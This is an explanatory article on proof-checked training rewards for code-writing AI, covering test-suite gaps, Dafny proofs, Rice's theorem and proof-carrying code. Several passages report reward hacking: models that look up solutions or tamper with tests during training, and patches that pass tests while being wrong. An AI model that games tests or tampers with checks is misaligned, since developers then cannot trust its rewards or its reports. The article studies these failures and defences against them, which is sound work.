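# Proof-checked rewards for code: what they gain against undecidability and what they leave to the specification

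## How a program verifier becomes a training reward

A proof-checked reward is a training signal for AI models that write computer programs. The model submits a program with a proof that it meets a formal specification, and earns the reward only if a separate program, the checker, accepts the proof. This is appealing because some incorrect programs pass the tests usually used to reward code. People who study the idea disagree about what limits it. Some point to the classical result in computability theory that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct. Others point to the specification, which may not capture what people wanted. Still others think neither problem matters much in practice, provided the checks cover only inputs up to a fixed size or the programs stay within a restricted language.

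### Rewards that a machine can compute

Reinforcement learning changes a model according to the scores of its own attempts. For code it usually works like this: the model makes several attempts at a task, a grading program scores each one, and an update to the model's parameters makes the high-scoring attempts more likely and the low-scoring ones less so. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives attempt i the advantage

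A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r stands for the rewards of all the attempts at the same task. A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future. If every attempt earns the same reward, there is nothing to compare and the task contributes nothing to the update.

No person has to read the attempts, so training can use a very large number of them. The technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (Xiaomi LLM-Core team, 2026) describes training steps of 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per step. At that volume, a fault in the grading program leads the model to learn the wrong thing.

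### Tests as the usual reward

For code, the grading program normally runs unit tests, which call the submitted program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a typical example, a coding agent receives a reward of 1.0 if all the tests pass at the end of its work and 0.0 otherwise. *MiMo-V2.6*, from Xiaomi, describes coding as especially well suited to reinforcement learning because tests run automatically, but warns that tests may overlook required behaviour, reject valid programs, or give different results on different runs.

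*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how tests can overlook wrong behaviour. The task is to check whether a number is prime, and the only test is that the program must return True for 3. The program `return n == 3` passes, although it rejects every other prime. Real test suites are larger, but sometimes not by much. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises that researchers use for training, has an average of 3.1 tests per task, compared with 105.4 per task in the extra set that a later project generated for it.

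Adding tests helps less than one might expect when faults are rare. Suppose that a program gives the wrong result on a fraction ε of inputs, and that a tester draws k inputs independently and at random. The probability that all k tests pass is

(1 − ε)^k.

In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues consider a faulty program that each test has an ε = 1/10,000 chance of catching. The program passes k = 1,000 tests with a probability of about 0.905. Bringing that probability below 5% would take roughly 30,000 tests.

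The formula describes random sampling, but programmers don't choose their tests at random. They test empty lists and boundary values, and they test for bugs they have seen before. This makes a test much more likely to catch the kinds of fault they have thought of, but helps little with other kinds. One example from Amrollahi and colleagues is the binary search in Java's standard library, which computed a midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2. On a large enough array, the sum exceeds the largest integer the variable can hold, and the result is wrong. The bug survived for nearly a decade because no test used an array that large.

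Audits of training tasks find many wrong programs that pass the tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks from GitHub in which tests hidden from the model decide the reward. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong, and for each of these the team had a script that exposed the fault when run. The team could not settle another 37.3%. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks whose tests they judged, at least one test rejected a correct fix, for instance because the test called a private function that the task description never mentions. Language models did most of this judging. The team counted a wrongful rejection only when they had a concrete patch that the tests rejected, but they relied on a model's opinion of whether that patch was a reasonable reading of the task.

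The number of holes an audit finds also depends on the model used to search for them. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used language models to search for patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference fix, across 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 57.8%. These are not failure rates, because a patch can behave differently from the reference fix without being wrong. Training is also a kind of search, and the models doing it keep getting stronger.

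A thin test suite accepts the same wrong program every time the model produces it, so these errors do not average out. If a grader flipped its verdicts at random, right answers would still earn more than wrong ones over many attempts. How much damage the repeated errors do is less clear. Zhang trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps, once with the original MBPP tests as the reward and once with the extra ones, and the two versions scored only 0.20 percentage points apart on tasks held out from training. That is reassuring for small models and short runs, but it doesn't show what happens when a capable model trains for longer.

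### Specifications and certificates

The intent ψ of a programming task is what the person who set the task wants the program to do. People rarely write down their intent in full. A specification φ is a formal statement of what a program must do. It typically consists of preconditions, which restrict the inputs, and postconditions, which the outputs must satisfy. A specification covers every input that its preconditions allow, while a test covers only one.

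Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, illustrate this with a small method called Find. It searches an array `a` for an integer `x` and returns the first index that holds `x`, or the array's length if `x` is absent. The language is Dafny, which comes with its own verifier. With the loop written a little more compactly than in their paper, the method looks like this:

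```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  // what the result must satisfy:
  ensures 0 <= i <= a.Length                    // (1) in range
  ensures i < a.Length ==> a[i] == x            // (2) a true match
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x  // (3) no earlier match
{
  i := 0;  // begin at the first element
  while i < a.Length && a[i] != x {
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

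The lines that begin with `ensures` are the postconditions, and anything after `//` is a comment. The first postcondition requires the returned index `i` to be between 0 and the array's length, inclusive. The second requires the element at `i` to equal `x` if `i` is below the length (`==>` means "implies"). The third requires that no element before `i` equals `x`. There are no preconditions, so the postconditions must hold for every array and every integer `x`. The code between the braces is a linear search that starts at index 0 and moves forward one element at a time until it finds `x` or reaches the end of the array.

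Together, the three postconditions allow exactly one answer for each input. If the array does not contain `x`, `i` must equal the array's length, because the first postcondition rules out anything larger and the second requires any index below the length to hold `x`. If the array does contain `x`, `i` must equal m, the first index where `x` occurs. A larger `i` would violate the third postcondition at m, and a smaller `i` would violate the second, because `x` does not occur before m.

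Omitting one of these conditions can make the specification nearly worthless. Without the third, a program that always returns `a.Length` without looking at the array meets the other two. Without the second, a program could meet the other two by always returning 0.

The specification defines what the program must do, and the certificate, π, must show that this particular loop does it. The certificate is a proof, or annotations that amount to one, which the model supplies along with the program. For Dafny it consists mostly of loop invariants, facts that hold every time execution reaches the top of a loop, and Find needs two of them. The checker accepts or rejects the program, specification and certificate together. Dafny's verifier turns them into logical statements called proof obligations and passes these to an automatic solver. It accepts only if the solver can prove every one.

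### Sound, complete, decidable, semi-decidable

A checker is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the specification φ. It is complete if it accepts every program that meets φ. Wilf and colleagues write Y for the set of programs that meet φ and Z for the set that the checker accepts, so soundness means Z ⊆ Y and completeness means Y ⊆ Z. Either property is trivial to obtain alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

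Tests are not a sound checker. If the only test for Find looks for 5 in the array [3, 5] and expects the answer 1, a program that always returns 1 passes. Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, are sound with respect to the specification, as long as the verifier and the software it runs on have no relevant bugs.

Verifiers are not complete, meaning that they reject some correct programs. The code for Find printed above is correct, but it has no invariants, so Dafny cannot finish the proof and rejects it. Time limits can also cause correct programs to be rejected. Ma and colleagues, for example, count any Dafny run longer than 30 seconds as a failure. A rejection can therefore mean that the program is wrong, that the proof is missing or faulty, or that the solver was too slow. For this reason, Wilf and colleagues trained only on programs that Verus accepted. A method like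 GRPO also pushes the model away from low-scoring attempts, so it could penalise correct programs that Verus had failed to verify.

Decidability, unlike soundness and completeness, is a property of questions rather than checkers. A question is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, whatever the input. For example, whether one whole number divides another is decidable by long division. A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no". Whether a given program halts on a given input is semi-decidable, because running the program confirms a "yes" once it halts, but a program still running after a week may halt tomorrow or never. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can answer this question in all cases, and Rice's theorem of 1953 extends the result to every non-trivial property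 of what programs compute.

### The reward, and the two questions it raises

With these pieces in place the reward takes one line. For a specification φ, a program p and a certificate π,

R(φ, p, π) = 1 if the checker accepts (φ, p, π), and 0 otherwise.

The task supplies φ, which the model must leave unchanged. The model writes p and π. For Find, it would receive the opening line and the three postconditions with an empty body, and would have to write both the loop and the invariants. Ma and colleagues trained one set of models on an all-or-nothing reward like this, to compare it with a graded version that gives partial credit for unfinished proofs.

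The formula has the same shape as the reward for tests, and a GRPO update would treat the two alike. But a 1 from a sound checker guarantees that the program satisfies φ, which passing tests does not. Suppose the model writes Find with `i := 1` in place of `i := 0`, so that the search skips the first element. On arrays of 10,000 distinct numbers, with `x` equally likely to be any of them, this program fails on one input in 10,000 and would pass a thousand random tests nine times in ten. A careful programmer would probably catch the bug with a test on the first element. A sound checker rejects the program whatever annotations the model attaches, because the program violates φ and so no valid proof exists.

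Such a reward raises two separate questions. The first is whether a machine can compute acceptance, which covers whether the checker always reaches a verdict and how many correct programs it rejects. The second is whether an accepted program does what was intended. Answering the first does not answer the second. Suppose someone wants to find a customer's most recent entry in a log that runs from oldest to newest. They need the last index that holds `x`, but they write down the three postconditions of Find. The model produces the loop with a valid proof, the checker accepts it, and R = 1, but the program returns the oldest entry whenever the customer has more than one. The checker worked correctly, but there was a specification error, which is a difference between φ and ψ. The result is a false reward, meaning a reward for a program that does not do what was intended.

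## The view that undecidability rules out a complete reward for code

A reward function is an algorithm, so it can't do anything that no algorithm can do. Some researchers conclude from this and Rice's theorem that a perfect reward for code is impossible. The theorem does rule out a certain kind of reward, and its exact wording determines which kind.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

A program computes a partial function from inputs to outputs, partial because the program may run forever on some inputs. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others compute a function that lacks it. By Rice's theorem, for every non-trivial property, no algorithm can take the text of any program, always stop, and correctly answer whether the program's function has the property.

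For the theorem to apply, the property must depend only on which outputs the program returns for which inputs. This excludes whether a program contains a `while` loop, which depends on its text and can be checked with a simple search. It also excludes whether a program stops within 1,000 steps on a given input, since that depends on running time, and we can check it by running the program for 1,000 steps. The theorem does apply to the correctness of Find, because its postconditions mention only inputs and outputs, and some programs meet them while others don't.

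The proof shows that an algorithm for such a property would also solve the halting problem. Take the property "computes the same function as Find", where arrays may have any length, and suppose that some algorithm D decides it. Now pick any program q and any input w, and write this program:

```
method T(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
{
  run q on w and discard the result;  // may never finish
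  i := Find(a, x);
}
```

If q halts on w, then T gets past its first line and returns what Find returns on every array. If q runs forever on w, then T never returns, so it does not compute the same function as Find. We can therefore tell from D's answer about T whether q halts on w. We can write T by mechanical editing, without running it, so D would decide the halting problem. Turing proved that this is impossible, so D cannot exist.

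The same argument works for other properties if we replace the call to Find with a call to a program that has the property, as long as a program that never returns anything lacks it. If a program that never returns anything has the property, we can apply the argument to the opposite property, which is enough because an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.

The proof also holds when the specification is precise and correct. Find's postconditions allow exactly one answer for each input, but it is still undecidable whether an arbitrary program gives that answer.

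### How hard correctness is

Some undecidable questions are harder than others. Logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy by the number of alternating blocks of "there exists" and "for all" needed in front of a condition that a machine can check. "Program q halts on w" needs one block, because it means that there exists a number of steps t such that q stops on w within t steps. This puts it in the class Σ1, where Σ means that "there exists" comes first and 1 is the number of blocks. The Σ1 questions are exactly the semi-decidable ones.

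"This program never returns a wrong answer" is instead a Π1 question, because it means that for all inputs and all numbers of steps t, if the program has stopped by step t, its answer is right. A single bad run refutes it, but no finite set of runs can confirm it, because an untested input may still fail. Reading the code can't always confirm it either. Suppose a program runs q on w and then returns −1, which is never a valid answer for Find. The program never returns a wrong answer exactly when q never halts on w. An algorithm that could confirm the claim whenever it is true of such a program could therefore confirm every case of non-halting. Combined with a simulation of q on w, which confirms halting, it would decide the halting problem.

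*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example with no artificial q. A gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. One short program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. The program passed all the tests, which ran for up to a million steps. The same kind of test caught, at step 1,001, a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million.

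"This program always stops with the right answer" is harder still. It says that for every input there exists a number of steps within which the program stops with the right answer. With two blocks and "for all" first, it is a Π2 question. Neither a yes nor a no is semi-decidable, and two programs adapted from Pérez-Acle's proof show why:

- The program T above is wrong exactly when q never halts on w, so an algorithm that confirmed every wrong program would confirm every case of non-halting.
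- A second program first simulates q on w for as many steps as the array has elements. If q halts within that time, the program loops forever, and otherwise it runs Find. This program is right exactly when q never halts on w, so no algorithm can confirm every right program either.

Even a device that correctly answered every halting question would not be enough for a complete reward. It could settle whether a program ever returns a wrong answer, because this amounts to asking whether a search for a wrong answer ever stops. But Pérez-Acle proves that it could not settle, for every program, whether the program responds to all inputs. Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete*, adds that asking whether any program meets a given specification is one level harder still. So a training team has no general method for removing tasks that have no solution.

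### Three demands that no reward can meet together

Ideally, a reward function that takes only the program as input would always halt, never accept a wrong program and never reject a correct one. Such a function would decide correctness, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that propose changes to themselves, where an automatic gate, such as a reward model or a test suite, accepts or rejects each change. For any gate that always stops, the paper constructs a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and then behaves so that the verdict is wrong. For Find, the candidate would return −1 if the reward function accepts it and run the correct search if the reward function rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own code in this way.

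Making the gate random doesn't help. If a gate that flips coins gave the wrong verdict with a probability of at most 1/3, an ordinary program could simulate every possible sequence of flips and take the more likely verdict. That program would always be right, which is impossible. Picking out one good attempt from many requires less than judging them all correctly, but Moser and colleagues prove that no procedure that always stops can do this reliably, even if it can read the code that generates the attempts. They have also written these proofs, except the one about randomness, in the proof-checking language Lean.

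Engineers also cannot make a sound checker complete by adding the right programs it misses one at a time, because Pérez-Acle shows that it must miss infinitely many. If it missed only finitely many, adding them all as a list would produce a sound checker that confirmed every right program, which is impossible. The missing programs need not be very long. For each of four simple sound checkers, 64 to 409 characters long, Pérez-Acle built a safe program that the checker could not accept and that was less than 1,000 characters longer than the checker.

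Real grading systems therefore fail to meet at least one of the three demands. Tests fail to meet the second, since they accept any wrong program that fails only on untested inputs. Ma and colleagues point out that a learned reward model is not limited to chosen inputs, but it only approximates correctness, and training against it drifts towards outputs that score well without being right.

Sound static analysers, which examine a program's text without running it, give up the third demand. In *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato (2018) model a verifier as an algorithm that always stops and answers "true" or "don't know" when asked whether a program has some property. They prove that, for a property of input-output behaviour, a sound verifier can confirm every true case only if the property is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do.

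The number of correct programs an analyser rejects depends on how crude it is. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude rule on small finite-state models of programs, accepting only models with no forbidden action anywhere in them. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. An exact method exists for models this small, so the rule rejected safe models because it was crude, not because of undecidability.

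The remaining option is a checker that doesn't always stop. It could try every input in turn, interleaving the runs so that none blocks the others, and reject a submission as soon as it finds a wrong answer. It would never reject a right program, but it would never accept any program either, so it would never give a reward. Training needs a verdict, so the checker needs a timeout and a rule for submissions that reach it. Passing them lets some wrong programs through, as happens with tests, while failing them rejects some right programs, as happens with slow Dafny runs.

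These results prove that difficult programs exist, but they don't show that a model in training will write them. Pérez-Acle also ran a safety test on 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a test of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. Unlike a random generator, a model in training learns to produce whatever earns the reward. Even so, there is little reason for it to learn to write programs that refer to their own grader when exploiting an ordinary gap in a test suite earns the same reward.

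### How researchers use the theorem

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for university teaching, uses the theorem to argue that automated code review can never give total guarantees, and that anyone who deploys it as if it could is making a false claim. This is right about a tool that is claimed to give a correct verdict on every program, but it doesn't apply to a tool that can return "don't know".

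The Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* that a perfect verifier for coding agents is not a realistic target. The paper's main argument is about intent, and Rice's theorem appears only in a footnote, as independent support from computability theory. Tests, scoring rubrics and reward models are all proxies for what the user wants, and users often can't say fully what they want until they see a result that gets it wrong. During training, the model learns to exploit any gap between the proxy and the intent. The team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers.

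The argument from intent would hold even if an algorithm could decide correctness, and the Qwen Team's evidence supports it. Some tasks referred to private Slack discussions that the model could not read, and some tests required solutions to repeat typing errors from the original code. During training, models looked up existing solutions or tampered with the tests. The team added a filter for faulty tasks and a monitor for suspicious behaviour. On three versions of the SWE-Bench benchmark, the share of tasks the model passed by such shortcuts then fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share it solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. None of these problems came from undecidability, and ordinary engineering removed most of them.

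Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the broadest claim, arguing in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify the safety of highly general AI systems infallibly, completely and in a practical amount of time. For unlimited inputs, the argument relies on Rice's theorem and on Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The paper argues that limiting the check to finite environments doesn't help, because Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that no algorithm can confirm every logical statement that holds in all finite structures. A single finite structure is decidable, as the paper concedes, but checking it can take impractically long in the worst case.

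The paper then applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. It shows that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it "remains safe after the next change". Adding a second AI system as a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor capable enough for the job would itself need checking. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

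That conclusion is too strong. The theorem shows that no single algorithm can make the prediction for all self-modifying systems, but for some of them the prediction is easy. For example, a program might return 0 on every input and, at each step, rewrite itself to return a number one higher. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it will clearly never return a negative number. Rewarding code is also easier than the problem discussed in this part of the paper, because the reward is based on each program after the model has written it and doesn't require predicting the next one.

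Gumbau Mezquita also argues that practical checks always leave room for evasion. For any check that looks at a finite set of inputs, the paper constructs a series of systems that behave well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound argument against tests, but it does not cover a checker that reads the code, because the paper defines a bounded verification scheme as one that examines only behaviour on a finite set of inputs. A short piece of code can determine what happens on infinitely many inputs, as the loop in Find does. The paper also discusses requiring an AI system to attach a proof of safety before it acts. Gumbau Mezquita objects that the system could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, but this is a loss of completeness, not of soundness.

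### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem is about a single algorithm that must handle all programs. It does not imply that the correctness of any particular program is unknowable. For example, two loop invariants are enough to prove Find correct. In *Of compiler warnings discussions*, a post on the website of the C analysis tool Frama-C, Cuoq (2013) explains that sound analysers can exist because people aren't interested in arbitrary programs and a few false alarms do not necessarily make an analyser unusable.

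A reward has more freedom than an analyser to reject correct programs, because the model chooses which program to submit. Infinitely many programs compute the same function as Find. One of them first searches for a counterexample to some false conjecture, finds it after a very long time, and only then looks at the array. Rejecting this program does no harm as long as the checker accepts the plain loop. For training, the checker needs to accept enough of the correct programs that a model can write, and Rice's theorem doesn't determine whether it does.

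The theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, and a judge that receives only the program. In the proof, D has to work out from the text of T alone whether q halts on w. If whoever wrote T also had to supply a proof that q halts on w, the judge would only need to check that proof.

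## The view that a supplied proof removes the obstacle

For the program T, the supplied proof can be as simple as a number t and the claim that q halts on w within t steps. The judge then runs q on w for t steps. If q has halted by then, T will get past its first line, and the rest of T is an ordinary call to Find. If q is still running, the judge rejects the submission, even though q might halt later. This procedure always finishes, and it never accepts a T that fails to return.

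Proof-checked rewards make the same exchange for correctness in general. The judge checks whether a supplied proof π shows that program p meets specification φ, rather than deciding this from p and φ alone. On this view Rice's theorem is true but irrelevant, because whoever wrote the program, rather than the judge, has to work out why it is correct.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea is older than language models. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system that has to run untrusted code inside its kernel, the core of the system, where one stray memory access can corrupt everything else. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) gives the technical details and divides the work between two parties. The code consumer, here the operating system, publishes a safety policy that sets rules for what a program may do, with preconditions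 and postconditions for calling it. The code producer writes the program, finds the loop invariants and proves that the program obeys the policy. The consumer checks the proof once and can then run the program any number of times without run-time checks.

A small tool turns the code, the invariants and the policy into a single logical formula, the verification condition, whose truth guarantees that the program is safe. The producer runs this tool to learn what to prove, and the consumer runs it again on the code it receives, so a proof about some other program fails to match. Tampering with the code usually breaks the proof, and if the altered code and proof still pass, the altered code also obeys the policy. The consumer therefore does not need to know who the producer is.

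Necula represented proofs so that checking one is a form of type checking, and reported that a simple version of the checker fits on a couple of pages. One test case was packet filters, small programs that pick out the network packets an application needs. Filters written in hand-tuned assembly language, with proofs attached, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in BPF, a language commonly used for the job. The BPF filters were slower because the operating system has to interpret them as they run. The difficulty was finding the proofs. Necula doubted that the method would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers would one day produce the proofs as they translated the code.

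eBPF, a descendant of BPF, lets users load small programs into the Linux kernel. The kernel analyses each program first and rejects some safe ones because it tracks only approximate ranges for many values. Sun (2025) proposed patches that would let users supply proofs where this analysis gets stuck. The kernel would generate a condition that allows the analysis to continue, a solver outside the kernel would prove it, and a checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel would check the proof. The kernel would not have to trust the solvers, which run to more than 500,000 lines.

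In one of Sun's examples, a program shifts a 32-bit number right by 31 places, copying the sign bit into the vacated places, which leaves either 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 then leaves either 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the result is −136, so it never runs. The existing analysis can't rule out −136, so it follows the branch, finds a mistake there and rejects the program. With the patches, the solver returns a 715-step proof that the branch is unreachable, and the analysis skips it. Sun reports that 403 of 512 previously rejected programs pass this way.

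This was a prototype and a request for comments, and Linux had not adopted it. Starovoitov (2025), who maintains this part of Linux, wrote in reply that this was "not a review yet" and asked what gaps the patches would close beyond the three examples in Sun's paper. Fink (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, a talk proposed for a Linux conference in October 2026, still describes a kernel that both discovers and checks why a program is safe. Fink's group in Munich has built its own prototype for a subset of eBPF, in which the certificate contains loop invariants and the checker never searches for them. *VEP* (2025) is a similar toolchain in which users annotate their programs and a small checker re-examines the compiled result.

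### The argument for code written by AI

Necula's scheme works the same way when the producer is a language model. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people should demand such proofs from AI systems they can neither understand nor trust, because a proof is easy to check and its validity does not depend on the aims of the system that wrote it. They add that creating the code and its proof together is often better than writing a proof for finished code.

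Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, treat the provider of a language model as the well-resourced producer and the programmer with a laptop as the consumer. In their prototype, GPT-4 wrote a Dafny function that joins a file name to a folder's path. The function had to satisfy rules against names that lead out of the folder, such as `../../etc/passwd`. The code verified at the first attempt. It passed because GPT-4 gave the function preconditions that exclude such names, which leaves the caller to rule them out. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend the scheme from programs to other AI outputs, such as tax calculations, but only for requirements that an algorithm can decide.

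These projects mostly check rules that apply to many programs. Amrollahi and colleagues instead want each coding task to have its own specification and each answer to come with a proof that it meets that specification. Theirs is the clearest statement of the view for AI-written code. They mainly discuss how to test models, but they also recommend using the proof checker's result as a training signal.

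Supporters of this view give two reasons why tests cannot establish correctness. A test suite covers finitely many inputs, and no algorithm can decide a question such as termination for all programs. A proof avoids both problems because someone constructs it for one particular program. For example, nobody can confirm by running a program that it stops on every input, but a proof in Lean can establish this by naming a quantity that shrinks with every recursive call and cannot shrink forever.

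Amrollahi and colleagues write that tests are computable and so cannot decide what no algorithm decides. The same limit applies to a proof checker, which would do no better if it received only the program. Its advantage comes entirely from the certificate, a finite text that can cover infinitely many inputs, as they note a little later. They describe this advantage as "sound acceptance, not complete decision" and accept that some correct programs will have no proof within the chosen logic, libraries or search budget.

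Their experiments distinguish programs proved wrong from those that merely lack a proof. If a model's program passes the tests, the model gets up to 50 attempts to prove that it meets the specification. If these fail, the model gets up to 50 more to prove that it doesn't, by giving an input on which the program violates the specification. A large share of programs end up with neither proof and receive no verdict. A training team could use the same split to penalise only programs proved wrong, instead of treating every missing proof as a mistake.

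### A proof of Find

Find shows what a certificate has to contain. Here is its loop again, with the annotations that the earlier version lacked:

```
  i := 0;
  while i < a.Length && a[i] != x
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length                    // (A)
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x  // (B)
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    i := i + 1;
  }
```

Invariant (A) states that `i` stays within range, and invariant (B) states that `x` does not occur at any position the loop has already passed. The `decreases` line gives a measure, a quantity that must shrink with every iteration. Dafny can usually infer a measure this simple, so programmers often leave the line out.

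The proof must first show that the invariants hold on entry, when `i` is 0. (A) requires 0 to lie between 0 and the array's length, which is true because the length is never negative. (B) requires that `x` not occur before position 0, which is true because there are no earlier positions.

Next, each iteration must preserve the invariants. Suppose both hold at the top of the loop and the loop condition is true, so `i` is below the length and `a[i]` is not `x`. The body adds 1 to `i`. Since `i` was a whole number below the length, `i + 1` is at most the length, so (A) still holds. (B) now also covers the old `i`, and it still holds because the loop condition ruled out `x` at that position.

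When the loop ends, the invariants must imply the three postconditions. Postcondition (1), that the result is in range, is invariant (A). Postcondition (3), that there is no earlier match, is invariant (B). For postcondition (2), suppose the final `i` is below the length. The loop condition is false because the loop stopped, but `i < a.Length` is true, so `a[i] != x` must be false. Therefore `a[i]` equals `x`, as required.

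The argument so far shows that any answer Find returns is right, but not that Find always returns one. (A) ensures that the measure `a.Length - i` is never negative, and each iteration lowers it by 1, so the loop runs at most `a.Length` times. Dafny also requires every array access to be in bounds. The loop reads `a[i]` only after checking that `i` is below the length, and (A) ensures that `i` is not negative.

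To see why checking this takes finitely many steps, it helps to write out one part in full. This is the proof that an iteration preserves (B):

```
1. forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x      assumption: (B) held before
2. a[i] != x                                 assumption: loop condition
3. 0 <= j < i + 1                            assumption, for an arbitrary j
4. j < i  or  j == i                         from 3, integer arithmetic
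5. if j < i, then a[j] != x                  from 1 and 3
6. if j == i, then a[j] != x                 from 2, putting j for i
7. a[j] != x                                 from 4, 5 and 6, by cases
8. forall j :: 0 <= j < i + 1 ==> a[j] != x  from 3 to 7, as j was arbitrary
```

For each line of the proof, a checker looks up the earlier lines cited there and confirms that the new line follows from them by the stated rule. This takes eight comparisons of short formulas. The checker never chooses an array or runs the loop. The result holds for arrays of any length because the symbols `a`, `i`, `j` and `x` stand for any values that satisfy the assumptions.

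The same exercise shows where the proof fails for the faulty version of Find that starts with `i := 1`. (B) fails on entry, because it requires that `x` is not at position 0 and nothing guarantees this. The model could weaken (B) to cover only positions from 1 upwards, and the new invariant would hold on entry and after every iteration. But it would not cover position 0, so postcondition (3) would no longer follow when the loop ends. (A) also fails on entry if the array is empty, because `i` is then greater than the array's length.

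### Why Rice's theorem does not apply

Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program returns for each input, and acceptance by the checker is not such a property. Dafny accepts Find with its two invariants and rejects it without them, though both versions compute the same function. Likewise, if q halts on w, the checker accepts T with a record of q's run and rejects it with no certificate. If q never halts on w, T is wrong, and no certificate will make a sound checker accept it. The checker never has to determine whether q halts.

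Supplying a proof does not remove the undecidability. Call a program provable if the checker would accept it with some certificate. Provability is semi-decidable because a machine can try every possible text as a certificate, shortest first, and stop when one passes. The search eventually succeeds if the program is provable and runs forever if it is not. Provability is therefore a Σ1 question, whereas whether a program always stops with the right answer is a Π2 question, and no algorithm can confirm every true case.

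With a sound checker, every provable program is correct. If every correct program were also provable, the search through certificates would confirm every correct program, which is impossible. So for any fixed sound checker, some correct programs have no certificate that the checker accepts.

It is possible to write down a correct program that has no certificate. The previous section described a program that simulates q on w for as many steps as the array has elements, loops forever if q halts in that time, and otherwise runs Find. Let q search the checker's own logic for a proof that 0 = 1. If the logic is consistent, q never finds one, so the program is correct. But a certificate for the program would amount to a proof, inside the logic, that the logic is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic. Adding the logic's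 consistency as a new axiom would let the checker accept this program, but the same construction would then produce another correct program that the enlarged logic can't certify.

Programs like this rarely come up in ordinary work, but *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) is a natural case. Carneiro wrote this checker for Lean proofs in Lean itself, partly to prove that the checker is correct. That proof needs added assumptions, because without them it would imply that Lean's logic is consistent, which Lean cannot prove.

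### What the incompleteness costs

Because the model chooses the program as well as the proof, a reward can reject many correct programs without harm, as long as each task has at least one solution that the model can prove correct. Necula described the same freedom in 1997. A code producer who can't prove that an array access is in bounds can insert a check before it, which makes the proof easy.

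Some tasks have correct solutions, but none that can be proved correct. Suppose the specification requires a program to return 1 if the search for a proof of 0 = 1 ever succeeds, and 0 otherwise. If the logic is consistent, a program that always returns 0 is correct, but proving it would again mean proving consistency. A less exotic task might be to return whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. One of two one-line programs is correct, but the model would have to settle the conjecture to earn the reward. People who write training tasks can avoid questions like these, and most practical specifications describe things that programmers already know how to do, with solutions whose correctness they could explain.

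Requiring a proof makes it easier to answer whether any program meets a given specification. According to Kim's result, this question is normally harder than whether a particular program is correct. If the program must come with a certificate, the question is only semi-decidable, since a machine can search through all pairs of programs and proofs. A training team still has no general way to recognise the tasks for which this search will never succeed.

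As a side effect, the reward favours the correct programs that are easiest to prove, and unless the specification covers speed, a slow program gets the same reward as a fast one. A model might therefore learn to submit a linear search where a programmer would have wanted a faster algorithm.

The length of proofs is a more serious limit than their existence. No computable formula can bound the length of the shortest proof given only the length of the program and its specification. If one could, a machine could decide whether a program is provable by computing the bound and trying every text up to that length as a certificate. But T is provable exactly when q halts on w, because a finite run of q can always be written out as a proof, and if q never halts then T is wrong. The machine would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

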